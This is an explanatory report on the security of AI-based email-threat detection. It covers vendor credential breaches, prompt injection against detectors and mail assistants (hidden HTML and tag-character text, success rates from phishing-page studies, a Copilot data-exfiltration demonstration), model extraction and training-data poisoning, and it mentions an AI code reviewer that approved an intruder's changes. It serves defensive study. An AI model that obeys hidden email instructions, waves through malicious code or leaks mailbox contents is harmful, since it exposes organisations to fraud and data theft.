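The intruders also queried, and may have extracted, encrypted credentials belonging to customers hosted in the United States and the United Kingdom. Mimecast used these credentials to connect to customers' staff directories, mail servers and cloud accounts. It knew of no case in which the intruders had decrypted or misused them, but advised those customers to reset them. The intruders also took email addresses and other contact information, and downloaded some source code. Mimecast believes the code was too incomplete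 to build any part of its service, and it found no sign that the intruders had changed it.

It is less clear whether the intruders read anyone's mail. Mimecast states three times in its final report that it has no evidence of access to email or archive content "held by us on behalf of our customers". That wording covers Mimecast's own storage, but the certificate gave access to mailboxes held by Microsoft. A later summary line omits that qualification but gives no further evidence. Neither statement describes what the intruders did after connecting to the tenants.

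US regulators later objected to how Mimecast had described the incident. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces Settlements with Four Issuers regarding Cybersecurity Disclosures* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that four companies, including Mimecast and Check Point, had "negligently minimized" the effects of SUNBURST-related intrusions. The companies settled for penalties ranging from $990,000 to $4 million. Customers who learn about a breach mainly from the vendor may therefore underestimate its effects.

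Mimecast asked affected customers to delete the old connection immediately and create one with a new certificate, which didn't interrupt mail delivery or the scanning of inbound and outbound mail. Microsoft disabled the stolen certificate at Mimecast's request, but only after most customers had switched, so customers who hadn't acted on the warning were still exposed until then. Slavin, who manages a rival vendor, dates the disabling to January 18, six days after the disclosure, in *mimecast certificate compromised by hackers*.

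Mimecast replaced the compromised servers, changed its certificates and encryption keys, and began monitoring its stored certificates more closely. It also started moving its Microsoft connections to OAuth, the standard behind the consent and token system described above. OAuth makes access easier to limit and revoke, but the vendor must still protect its secrets, keys or tokens.

### Tokens stolen through Salesloft Drift

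As of early December 2026, the Mimecast case is the only public report of intruders using an email security vendor's API access to enter customers' mailboxes. The lack of other reports is only modestly reassuring, because a thief's requests can look much like the vendor's own. Thefts from other software companies give a better idea of how such a breach might unfold.

Salesloft sells Drift, a chat tool for company websites. Customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of clients, sales and support requests, and some also connected it to email. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to these services.

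According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a group that Google calls UNC6395 used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, including user lists and support cases. The group then searched the data for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. Support cases are a good place to look because people sometimes paste passwords or keys into requests for help.

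Google's analysts knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. Tyler McLellan, one of the analysts, said a single token stolen from Salesloft had let the attackers access tokens for any organisation linked to Drift. Cloudflare and Proofpoint disclosed that intruders had reached their Salesforce records, but said the theft didn't extend to the mail their products scan.

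The group reached far fewer mailboxes. On August 9, it used tokens for a separate integration, Drift Email, to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It could access only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same organisation. The figure of 700 therefore isn't a count of organisations whose mailboxes the group read. A company could still have lost private correspondence if staff had copied emails into a support case.

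Early reports understated the problem. Salesloft first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google didn't confirm that the group had also stolen email tokens until August 28, so customers who waited for proof that mail was involved would have lost the nineteen days since the mailbox access. Google also advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

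### Outlook mailboxes reached through Todoist

Todoist is a to-do list app with an Outlook add-in that lets users turn emails into tasks. In November 2026, an intruder used the add-in's credentials to read mail. On its known issues page, Todoist confirms the incident and tells add-in users to reconnect through a new app.

*Todoist : une cyberattaque expose les données de milliers d’utilisateurs* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reports that an intruder began using a stolen credential for Todoist's source code system at 14:04 UTC on November 22. The intruder altered automated workflows in three code repositories to collect more credentials. By 06:06 the next morning, one of these had given the intruder administrative control over the system that checks employees' logins. The intruder then changed an employee's login settings and used that person's account to enter Todoist's cloud systems. By 09:08, the intruder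 could query databases and run commands in production.

Faisal (2026), in *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits*, reports that Todoist's AI code reviewer treated an intruder's changes as ordinary work. Chief executive Amir Salihefendić said a junior developer would have raised the alarm. An AI reviewer can still be useful, but a vendor shouldn't let its approval alone put a change into a workflow that can reach production credentials.

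The intruder searched connected Outlook mailboxes for messages about developer tools, login details, cryptocurrency and file sharing. The results included subject lines, sender information, the first 255 characters of messages, the names and sizes of attachments, and links to some attachments. An excerpt of 255 characters can easily hold a login code or a temporary password, even though the results were less than a full copy of a mailbox.

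Lazzaroni says about 0.001% of users were affected in this way, which is roughly 500 people based on Faisal's figure of more than 50 million users. The intruder also downloaded email addresses and old password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) for about 6% of users.

Todoist detected an unexpected administrator account at 17:01 on November 23, nearly 27 hours after the intruder first used the stolen credential. It disabled the Outlook integration the next day. Todoist still didn't know how the intruder had obtained the first credential, according to the official notice quoted in SafeinAI's *Todoist says an attacker copied sign-in details from some older accounts* (2026).

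A similar break-in at an email-threat detection service could do more harm, because many of these services can read and delete mail across a whole organisation. The Todoist add-in reached only the mailboxes of people who had connected it.

A breach can also spread from a supplier to its customers, and then to their customers. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* describes how an employee of Context.ai, a software company, downloaded a cheat for the game Roblox that contained credential-stealing malware. The attackers used stolen credentials and tokens to reach Context.ai's customers, including Vercel, a web-hosting company where an employee had signed up for a Context.ai product. They then took credentials belonging to Vercel's customers from Vercel's systems.

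### What stolen source code gives an attacker

Trellix, which sells email security among other products, disclosed in May 2026 that an intruder had gained access to "a portion" of its source code repository. The company said it had found no evidence that the intruder had affected its code release and distribution process, or that anyone had exploited the code. Expert Insights' *Trellix Confirms Source Code Repository Breach* (2026) reports that Trellix has more than 50,000 customers and protects 200 million devices. Trellix's statement does not indicate that the breach directly exposed any of those devices.

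An extortion group called RansomHouse claimed responsibility and published screenshots as proof that it had reached internal Trellix services, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Group Takes Credit for Trellix Hack*. heise online's *Trellix breach* reports that the group claimed to have encrypted data on April 17, which Trellix neither confirmed nor ruled out. It was also unclear which repositories the group had copied, and therefore whether they included the email product.

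Source code can help an attacker find flaws, such as a place where the program inserts a file name into a command. Attackers can already take apart the software on an appliance they have bought, as watchTowr did with Barracuda's gateway. They can't normally do this with a cloud service, so they learn more from stealing its code. The code may also contain passwords or keys that a developer left in it. A detection product's code may reveal which features of a message the service checks and which senders it exempts.

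Someone who steals the vendor's source code gets customers' mail only if examples were put there for testing, and can open mailboxes only if the code contains working credentials. Vendors usually store a trained model's numerical settings separately from the code that runs it, so the thief might learn how the service prepares an email for the model without obtaining the model.

CrowdSec (2026), another security company, learned in September 2026 that its private code had leaked in May. It argued that the leak couldn't do it much harm, because its product depends on a large network of users and much of the code had changed since. It also searched the code for credentials that would let an intruder go further and found none. That search is the most useful part of the response, because customers can't easily check a vendor's claim that its code alone is harmless, and an intruder would have had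 ample time to use a working key in the four months before CrowdSec learned of the leak.

An intruder who can change code is much more dangerous than one who can only copy it. The intruder at Todoist changed automated workflows and used them to collect credentials. *1Password Breach Exposes Customer Data, Internal Source Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a hacker compromised the password manager through an employee's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and used it to push malicious code and steal customer records.

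The hacker didn't get into 1Password's customer vaults. A password manager can encrypt vaults with keys that only its customers hold, so the company can't read them. An email-threat detection service can't protect mail from its own systems this way, because it has to read the text to judge it.

### Which credential defences would have helped?

**Short-lived credentials** work best against a thief who copies a token and uses it later. If Salesloft's intruders already had the Drift tokens in June, an expiry of a few hours would have made them useless by August. Larsen and colleagues recommend session time limits in Salesforce for a similar reason. Vendors can also avoid storing permanent secrets by having their cloud provider issue each server a temporary proof of identity. But an intruder who controls a server can keep requesting new credentials, so a short lifetime would have done little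 against Todoist's intruder on November 23.

**Hardware-held keys** are much harder to copy. The vendor keeps its private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs statements without revealing the key. This would probably have stopped the Mimecast intruders from taking the key and connecting from their own machines. They could still have had the device sign requests while they controlled a server allowed to use it. But they would have had to work through Mimecast's systems, where monitoring could catch them, and they could not have obtained new tokens once they were removed. A hardware module offers less protection for refresh tokens, because the vendor's software has to handle those tokens directly.

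**Location restrictions** that accepted the certificate only from Mimecast's own IP addresses would have blocked the intruders in that case, who connected from other addresses. In the Drift theft, some requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and others came from servers rented from DigitalOcean and Amazon. An approved list would have blocked these too, as long as it included only the vendor's specific servers and not a cloud provider's whole range.

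Customers can't always restrict the addresses from which a vendor's program connects. Microsoft's location rules have applied to programs that a customer registers in its own tenant, not to programs that a vendor shares among many customers. A buyer can ask whether the vendor supports a separate registration in the buyer's tenant or enforces its own address limits. Neither measure would help against an intruder who sends requests from inside the vendor's network, as Todoist's intruder may have done after gaining the ability to run commands there.

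Alerts on unusual reading are difficult to tune for a detection service because it reads large amounts of mail every day. The type of request may be more revealing than the volume. A service that normally fetches each new message has little reason to search old mail for "password" or "cryptocurrency". New client software can also be a warning sign. One program used in the Drift theft identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". UNC6395 deleted its query jobs but this didn't affect the logs, so customers could still search them for signs of the theft.

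The customer should keep its own copy of the mailbox provider's access logs, since a compromised vendor may lose or alter its records. In the Mimecast case, Microsoft raised the alarm. Todoist's monitoring detected its intruder only about four hours after the bulk download of user records, through a suspicious administrator account.

Revoking credentials quickly limits the damage whichever credential the thief has, but someone has to decide to do it before the investigation is complete. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20, after at least eleven days of theft. Todoist disabled its Outlook integration within about a day of detecting the intruder.

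Cutting off an API-integrated service also stops it from scanning and removing mail, so a vendor may hesitate to do it. Restoring the service can take longer than switching it off. For example, after Todoist replaced its Outlook app, the new one could appear as unverified until Microsoft completed its checks, and some organisations blocked it until an administrator approved it. A fraudster could exploit such a delay by sending employees a fake request to reconnect.

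An administrator can disable the vendor's program in the organisation's own tenant without waiting for the vendor. This stops the program from obtaining new tokens there, although an existing access token may work until it expires. It helps to practise this in advance and decide which built-in filters to rely on while the program is disabled. Afterwards, the customer should replace any passwords, keys or recovery codes that were in mail the thief could reach, because deleting the messages won't invalidate any the thief has already copied.

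## Can an email instruct the AI that judges it?

An email can sometimes instruct the AI that judges it. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the vendor's software joins its prompt and a stranger's email into one sequence for the model to read. Training teaches the model to give the prompt priority, but nothing enforces this as firmly as a database blocks SQL injection by treating marked values as data rather than commands.

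The model can't disregard what the email claims, because it has to weigh those claims to reach a verdict. For example, an email may state that it is part of a security training exercise, and sometimes that is true. An attacker can therefore mislead the model with a plausible lie as well as with a command. Microsoft (2025) notes that even a plain text file can carry the attack, with no special format or encoding.

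### How text reaches the model but not the reader

A visible instruction for an AI to approve a fake invoice would make the accounts clerk suspicious, so attackers usually hide such instructions. Most business email uses HTML, the language of web pages. The clerk's mail program displays the formatted message, while a detection service may give its model the HTML itself or all the text extracted from it. Attackers can hide text by setting its font size to zero, matching its colour to the background, or putting it in an HTML comment, which mail programs don't display. Many emails also include a plain-text version for programs that can't show HTML, and the service may read both versions even though the clerk sees only one.

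Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes "tag" characters that correspond to English letters, digits and punctuation. Most programs don't display them, but a model may be able to read a sentence written in them. Security researchers call hiding text this way ASCII smuggling.

### Tests on phishing websites

In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested hidden instructions on language models that check websites for phishing. Their results matter for email because many services follow the links in a message. If a model then judges the linked page, the attacker gets a second chance to influence the model, with far more room for text.

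In the paper's threat model, the attacker controls the whole site, including its address, HTML and images. The page must still steal passwords and look ordinary to victims. The detector reads the address, the HTML and a screenshot. The attacks fall into five main techniques, grouped by intended effect.

| Technique | Intended effect | Example | Success against GPT-5 with a simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
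| Legitimate pretexting | A "not phishing" verdict | The page claims to be a university research site | 58.3% |
| Role hijacking | A careless judgement | The text asks the model to judge as someone in a hurry | 35.6% |
| Safety policy triggering | A refusal to answer | The text contains a request for something dangerous | 15.9% |
| Tool/function hijacking | An answer the software can't read | The text asks for a reply in Esperanto | About 45% (worked out from the totals) |
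| Content flooding | Delay, cost or a garbled answer | The text asks for a full copy of the page's HTML | 42.8% |

The attacker can put this text in six places:

- the page's metadata, such as its title and description
- scripts and comments
- elements that the browser doesn't display
- displayed text that people overlook, such as a tiny footer
- images
- the web address

An email offers most of the same places, although mail programs generally don't run scripts.

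For the main experiment, Koide and colleagues imitated the login pages of ten well-known brands and inserted 25 different messages at eight positions in the HTML, which made 2,000 pages. They tested four models in three set-ups: a prompt that asked only whether the page was phishing, a long prompt with detailed checks, and their own defence, InjectDefuser. Without the inserted messages, every model recognised all ten pages as phishing in repeated trials.

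| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| xAI Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Google Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

These attack success rates count every result except a valid "phishing" verdict as a success for the attacker, including refusals and unreadable answers. GPT-5's 39.9% is therefore not the share of pages it called safe.

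The detailed prompt helped GPT-5 but made Grok 4 Fast more vulnerable. With that prompt, false claims of legitimacy worked on Grok 4 Fast 99.8% of the time. A vendor that switches models therefore can't assume its old prompt will still work.

Text hidden in the HTML generally worked better than text in the visible page or in images. Against Llama 4 with the simple prompt, text in scripts and comments succeeded 98.6% of the time. Gemma 3 rarely followed instructions in images, probably because it couldn't read the text. A model that reads images better may be more vulnerable to such instructions.

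A separate test of web addresses used 200 samples. GPT-5 failed on 20% of them with the simple prompt. One well-known phrase, which tells a model to disregard its instructions, caused all of these failures by making GPT-5 refuse to answer every time. InjectDefuser reduced GPT-5's failures to zero, but Grok 4 Fast failed more often with InjectDefuser (8%) than with the detailed prompt (2%).

Asking the model a narrower question reduced the risk but did not remove it. Some phishing detectors use a language model only to decide whether a page asks for a password or to identify the brand it shows. On 40 test pages for each task, GPT-5 gave a wrong or unusable answer 20% of the time on the password question and 12.5% on the brand question.

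### What InjectDefuser does

The first part of InjectDefuser is a stricter prompt. It places the page's content between markers with random identifiers, so an attacker can't guess how to fake the end of the untrusted section. It also splits the web address into its parts, which makes the true domain easier to see. The prompt instructs the model to treat everything between the markers as evidence, not to follow any instructions there, and to reject excuses such as "demo" or "research".

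The second part looks up facts that the attacker didn't write. A small model extracts the brand name from the page's title and description, and a database supplies the brand's genuine domains for comparison. In the main experiment, that database covered the brands the test pages imitated. A real service's database would have gaps, and an attacker could leave the brand out of the title.

The third part checks the answer's format. It requires certain fields and permitted values, corrects small errors, and flags serious ones as possible injections.

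Koide and colleagues tested the three parts only together, arguing that removing one would create an unrealistic system, so the results don't show how much each contributed. All five of GPT-5's remaining failures were malformed answers, so it never called a phishing page safe in 2,000 attempts. A service that held every page with a malformed answer would have stopped all five. Llama 4 still failed on most pages, and its explanations mentioned an injection only three times, compared with 871 for GPT-5. The markers and warnings evidently depend on the model responding to them.

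The attacks also worked when inserted into real phishing pages, and InjectDefuser again reduced their success. In the controlled experiment with GPT-5, processing each site took 14.65 seconds on average, including 3.08 seconds for InjectDefuser's own steps. An email gateway could hold a message for that long, but an API-integrated service would leave it in the inbox during processing.

### Lower success rates with emails

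Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested email text directly, using a framework they call LLM-PEA. When they gave phishing emails one added instruction to classify everything as safe, Grok-3 misclassified 12.3% of them, GPT-4o misclassified 4.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4 misclassified 1.3%. The models might have made some of these mistakes without the instruction.

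The paper also reports 1,134 tests that used 189 phishing emails rewritten in polished business language, each paired with six kinds of injection. Claude missed 2.9% of these, Grok-3 1.6% and GPT-4o 1.1%. The paper's conclusion mentions attack success rates of 10–40%, but most of its injection results are well below that.

The injections seem to have backfired on two of the models. When the emails had only been rewritten in good grammar, Claude missed 12.7% of them and GPT-4o missed 4.2%. Both models missed a smaller share of the same emails once they contained an injection, perhaps because an order to call an email safe is itself suspicious.

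This doesn't show that email is inherently safer than the web. Hasan and colleagues used six blunt messages, most of which named the desired verdict, while Koide and colleagues used 25 varied ones, some with believable cover stories. The studies also treated failures in opposite ways. Hasan and colleagues excluded answers they couldn't interpret, so an attack that caused a refusal or a garbled reply wouldn't have counted at all.

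Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available, and a more recent test is encouraging. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited strangers to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. None of more than 6,000 emails succeeded, although the assistant had only a short set of security rules. However, it had been told not to reply, though it was able to, and it inferred early on that it was part of an exercise. Refusing to reveal a secret is also easier than judging an invoice, because no honest email gives the assistant a reason to reveal it.

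Newer models are also vulnerable. The security company PromptArmor reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks worked on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The tests involve long office tasks in which the model can use tools, so the results are more relevant to an agent that investigates mail than to a model that only scores it.

### Injections aimed at assistants

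Attackers have put hidden instructions in real emails, some of them aimed at assistants that summarise a user's mail or act on it. These instructions can do damage even if the detection service reads the email correctly, because the service may still deliver the email and the assistant may then follow them.

Barracuda had found malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails by July 2025 (*Threat Spotlight*, 2025). *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a more elaborate campaign that the company reported on October 7, 2026. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and a hidden instruction for the AI assistant. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the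 assistant to add a fake priority task that changed a supplier's payment details.

Sublime Security, another email security vendor, observed a similar fraud on October 22. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the emails demanded about $88,000 and mostly went to financial controllers. A hidden instruction, written in tag characters, told an assistant to forward the email and its PDF to an address that appeared to belong to the target's own accounts department, so that the invoice would arrive from a colleague. When Sublime tried the email on several models, some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and others identified the injection and recommended reporting it.

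### Injections aimed at detectors

The clearest case of an email instructing a detector was sent on September 6, 2025, and posed as an invoice from Booking.com. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that the security company StrongestLayer found a large block of hidden text in it. The text instructed an "LLM" to classify the email as benign. It also included irrelevant remarks in several languages, probably to confuse filters that check which language an email uses.

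TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes phishing emails whose plain-text part contained instructions for AI systems to reason in many layers and produce at least ten perspectives. This looks like an attempt at content flooding, but the researcher who found it couldn't rule out random filler or a false flag.

Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, analyse a phishing email that Sublime's product caught. Far below the visible message, the attacker placed small grey text that imitated data about the user's open browser tabs, followed by first-person remarks in the voice of an AI assistant. Scholten and Filar believe the attacker meant a security model to mistake the text for its own reasoning, but the text contains no request to classify the email as safe. They also suggest it could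 be a tracking marker, and it might even be left over from an AI tool the attacker used to write the email.

Attackers more often hide harmless text that gives no instructions. Bertiger and Wescott, writing for Sublime in 2026, found a passage from an Adidas newsletter in one scam and part of a romance novel in another. The attacker hopes that enough innocent text will outweigh the suspicious part. Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection and say that "ignore previous instructions"-style attacks make up under 1% of what they see. Barracuda calls the same trick text salting, and the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that Barracuda found over one million phishing emails that used it. These emails contain no instructions for a model to follow, so counting them as prompt injections makes attacks on language models look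 far more common than they are.

Attempts to instruct detectors are therefore real, but probably still rare. Koide and colleagues searched a public database of scanned websites for malicious pages with such text and found no clear example. Nobody can infer the success rate from vendors' reports, because vendors mostly write about emails they caught. If an injection had worked, the detector would have marked the email as safe, and nobody would have had a reason to look at it.

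### Invisible characters that only split words

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a Microsoft search for hidden instructions in email that looked for tag characters. The search matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. Heavy use of the characters continued on weekdays until mid-May, with a peak of 2.37 million messages in a day.

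The messages the researchers examined contained no hidden instructions. They offered business loans, and the sender had inserted a single invisible character into words such as "funding". The recipient still saw the whole word, but a filter searching for that exact word wouldn't find it. A language model could also have trouble, because it processes text in short pieces called tokens, and the extra character can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

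The trick doesn't seem to have worked well against Microsoft. Microsoft (2026) reports flagging over 99% of the messages with checks that didn't depend on spotting the tag characters, such as the reputation of senders and links. This is the vendor's own figure, and the campaign used hundreds of throwaway domains, which such checks are good at catching. A real supplier's hijacked account would have a much better reputation.

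### How much harm a fooled model can do

If a model only scores messages, a successful injection gets one bad email past one detector, and other detectors may still catch it. But the attacker can reuse the wording against every customer whose mail goes through the same model. The wrong verdict could also enter the training data and affect later versions of the model.

A model that can release mail from quarantine is more dangerous because it can overrule detectors that were right. Suppose the gateway quarantines the clerk's fake invoice because of its link. The clerk asks for its release, and an AI agent reads the invoice to decide. Hidden text that had no effect on the link check could now lead the agent to release the email. Microsoft's triage agent can't move mail, so the danger there is that it wrongly closes an alert. Sublime Security's agent has a larger role. *Shut down prompt injection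 attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* states that it fully automates both the triage and the remediation of emails that users report.

The most serious case is a model that can search other mailboxes. An analyst might want this feature to find every copy of a phishing email, but an attacker could instruct the model to look for passwords or contracts. The attacker would then need a way to get the results out. Embrace the Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes a researcher's 2024 demonstration of such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email made Copilot use its search tools and hide what it found in a link, written in invisible characters. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot could have been hacked by some very low-tech methods* notes that the attack needed Copilot to read the email and have access to other programs.

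Copilot searches only what its user can open, but a detection service's application permissions may cover the whole organisation, so an agent with the same permissions could expose far more. If the agent can choose which web pages to open, it could also send stolen text to the attacker without anyone clicking a link, by opening an address on the attacker's server that contains the text.

### Removing what the reader can't see

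The service can remove invisible characters and undisplayed text before the model reads a message. Kochavi and Wolstencroft recommend doing this before both keyword matching and reading by an AI assistant. This step restores the word "funding" and removes an instruction written in tag characters. Koide and colleagues' results also support it, since hidden text was generally more effective than visible text.

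Hidden text isn't proof of an attack. Newsletters often hide a line of preview text, and the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales use invisible tag characters. The first version of Microsoft's search wrongly flagged emails containing those emojis. It makes sense for the service to record what it removed and pass that record to other detectors as evidence, without showing the hidden text to the language model.

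Microsoft's filter can also take a picture of the message and extract the words from it, which gives the model text closer to what the clerk sees. Faint or tiny writing may survive this process, and ordinary visible text always will. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that an invented conversation in visible text misled an AI summariser.

### Limiting what the model's answer can do

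Marked boundaries and warnings in the prompt are easy to add, and they helped every model in the main experiment, but the results varied too much for a vendor to rely on them alone. A vendor should test them on the model it uses and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

A fixed output format also limits the damage. If the model can return only a category and a score, it can't pass a malicious link to the clerk or a new instruction to another agent. The software can also spot a reply that breaks the format, such as one in Esperanto. But the format check does little against an email that falsely claims to be a training exercise, because a wrong verdict can still fit the format.

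Checks that don't involve language are harder to manipulate, because hidden text can't change a sender's domain, the age of a link's website or the list of people the clerk usually writes to. An injection is therefore most useful to a fraudster who writes from a supplier's hijacked account, where the wording may be the best remaining clue. Separately comparing the bank details with earlier invoices would still help, as would phoning the supplier on a known number.

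The vendor can also let the language model raise the suspicion score but never lower it. An injection could then only make an email look worse, which is of little use to an attacker, or stop the model from raising the score. However, the model could no longer clear harmless emails that other detectors had wrongly flagged, which is one of its more useful functions. A reasonable compromise is to let the model cancel weak warnings but not strong ones, such as a warning about a link to a known phishing page.

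The model's access to tools needs the tightest limits. A model that scores mail doesn't need to search mailboxes, send messages or choose which websites to open. If an investigation requires a search, ordinary software can look for other copies of the same email and return a count, so the model never sees the contents of anyone's mailbox. A person should approve any release from quarantine that overrules a strong warning. These limits work even when an injection succeeds, so they are more dependable than trying to recognise every hostile sentence.

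### When the model refuses or fails

The service also needs a rule for emails that get no verdict. If it delivers them, an attacker only has to make the model refuse to judge the email, which is easier with some models than getting a false "clean" verdict. The risk is greater with an API-integrated service, because the email is already in the inbox when the service scans it.

Treating every failure as malicious would defeat these attacks, but Koide and colleagues warn that it would also block legitimate content whenever the system failed for an unrelated reason. Attackers could also exploit the rule, for example by filling in a company's web form with a phrase that triggers refusals, so that the resulting emails never reach the sales team.

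A better rule is to retry once with a stripped-down version of the message, or with a different model, and then rely on the other detectors. If those find nothing wrong and the sender is familiar, the service can deliver the email with a warning. If the sender is new or the email asks for a payment, it can hold the email for a person to check. Limits on time and output length keep content flooding from delaying other mail or running up the bill. Irarrázaval's 6,000 emails cost more than $500 to process, and a large organisation can receive that many in a morning.

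## Can outsiders copy the detection model or corrupt its training?

Researchers have copied part of a commercial email filter (model extraction) and, in experiments, corrupted the training of other filters (data poisoning). Attackers can deliver both attacks through the same channels as ordinary mail.

### Proof Pudding

In 2019, Proofpoint's Email Protection gateway wrote its spam models' scores into the headers of messages it scanned. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes code that collects scored emails and trains a "copy-cat model for abuse". The code became known as Proof Pudding, and the weakness as CVE-2019-20634.

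MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how Pearce and Landers copied the gateway's scoring model. They sent many emails through the gateway and read the scores in the headers. They picked one score that tracked several others and generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They then trained a neural network to predict that score from the words in an email, ignoring word order. The copy let them test wording without sending any emails. Words such as "calculation" and "asset" raised the score, while "software" and "unsub" lowered it. They used these findings to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real gateway.

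A sender doesn't normally see headers that the recipient's gateway adds. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that if someone wrote to a nonexistent address, the gateway could pass the message to the customer's mail server, which might return it as undeliverable with the score still in its headers. An attacker could therefore collect scores without controlling any mailbox behind the filter.

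Accounts differ on how effective the copied model was. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the official vulnerability record, mentions delivering malicious emails only as the attacker's goal. MITRE and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, both state that the crafted emails bypassed the gateway. Proofpoint replied that the copied score was an interim one that the product didn't use directly to block spam, or at all to block malware. Most customers also had a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10.

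None of these accounts gives the number of crafted emails that reached an inbox. The case is good evidence that outsiders can copy a scoring model when they can see its scores, but weaker evidence that a copy of one model can get malicious mail past a complete service, which also checks senders, links and attachments.

### What hiding the score achieves

A score from 1 to 999 gives an attacker much more information than a verdict of "delivered" or "blocked". If changing one word moves the score from 480 to 495, the attacker learns that the change helped. An attacker who sees only the verdict learns nothing from most one-word changes, because they don't change it.

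Hiding the score makes copying slower, but an attacker can still search for the point where the verdict changes. If a delivered email and a blocked one differ in 16 words, the attacker can find a word that changes the verdict in about four tests, by changing half of the remaining candidates each time. Learning how thousands of words interact would take far more tests.

Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail for nonexistent addresses at the gateway, which stops the returned messages. It also let customers leave out the score header, and said this wouldn't affect detection. Other services can take the same precaution with verdicts. Cloudflare's verdict header has six possible values, so it reveals less than a score out of 999, but still more than a sender needs. The customer's own systems can use the header and then remove it before any message goes back outside.

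An attacker who can submit enough queries may be able to copy a model even if it gives only coarse answers. MITRE describes researchers who ran harmless and malicious files through Kaspersky's antivirus product and trained a copy of its model on the predictions. Most of the malware they altered with the copy's help then evaded the real product. They had also reverse-engineered the component that prepared files for Kaspersky's model, so they didn't rely on the predictions alone.

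Limits on the number of tests work best when each test requires an account. The vendor of a file-scanning tool, for example, can cap each customer's scans. An email filter has to accept mail from strangers, so an attacker can avoid a per-sender limit by itself by spreading tests over many domains and recipients. The vendor can still look for patterns such as hundreds of nearly identical messages from new domains to a few mailboxes, and delay or stop its responses to them.

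Attackers can also learn about the filter from which messages get delivered. A reply from the recipient confirms that a message arrived, and a click on a link or the loading of an image from the sender's server may confirm it too. An attacker with a mailbox behind the same filter can check directly. Vendors can't hide this information without also hiding delivered mail from its recipients.

Some attacks need no feedback from the target filter. Lowd and Meek tested two older types of spam filter in 2005 and found that a sender could get half of the blocked spam past either one by adding words typical of legitimate mail. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tried a related method on filters built from the early language models GPT-2 and BERT. They attacked a simpler filter of their own to find words that helped spam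 get through, then added those words to spam meant for the language models. They report that the language models were vulnerable, but these filters processed at most 32 tokens of each message, roughly a couple of sentences, so words added at the beginning could push the original spam past that limit. A commercial service that processes the whole message should be harder to evade this way.

### How outsiders' mail becomes training data

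Unlike copying the model, poisoning its training data can change the filter's verdicts on other people's mail. The most obvious way to do this is through user reports, since anyone who controls an account at a customer organization can report good mail as spam or spam as good. Microsoft grades these reports, which stops many crude attempts.

Attackers can also corrupt training through automatic labels. People can't label all the mail a large service scans, so software supplies many of the labels. It may label a message as spam because another detector blocked it, or because it went to a decoy address that no real person uses. An attacker who discovers a decoy address can get almost any text labelled as spam by sending it there.

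Models of normal correspondence learn from outsiders' messages even when nobody labels them. Darktrace's *How AI email security reduces the burden on human defenders* describes the company's system as continuously updating its model of what is normal as employees' habits change. Every message from a supplier's account can change that model slightly, including any that a fraudster sends from it.

Users have poisoned a deployed product through its feedback loop, though it was a chatbot rather than an email-threat detector. The chatbot, Tay, trained on its conversations with Twitter users, and MITRE records that users coordinated to teach it offensive language.

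### From SpamBayes to SpamDam

In the classic experiment on email, from 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads that scored each word by how often it appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an earlier experiment, from 2004, in which adding common words to spam reduced the share of a filter's spam verdicts that were correct, from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

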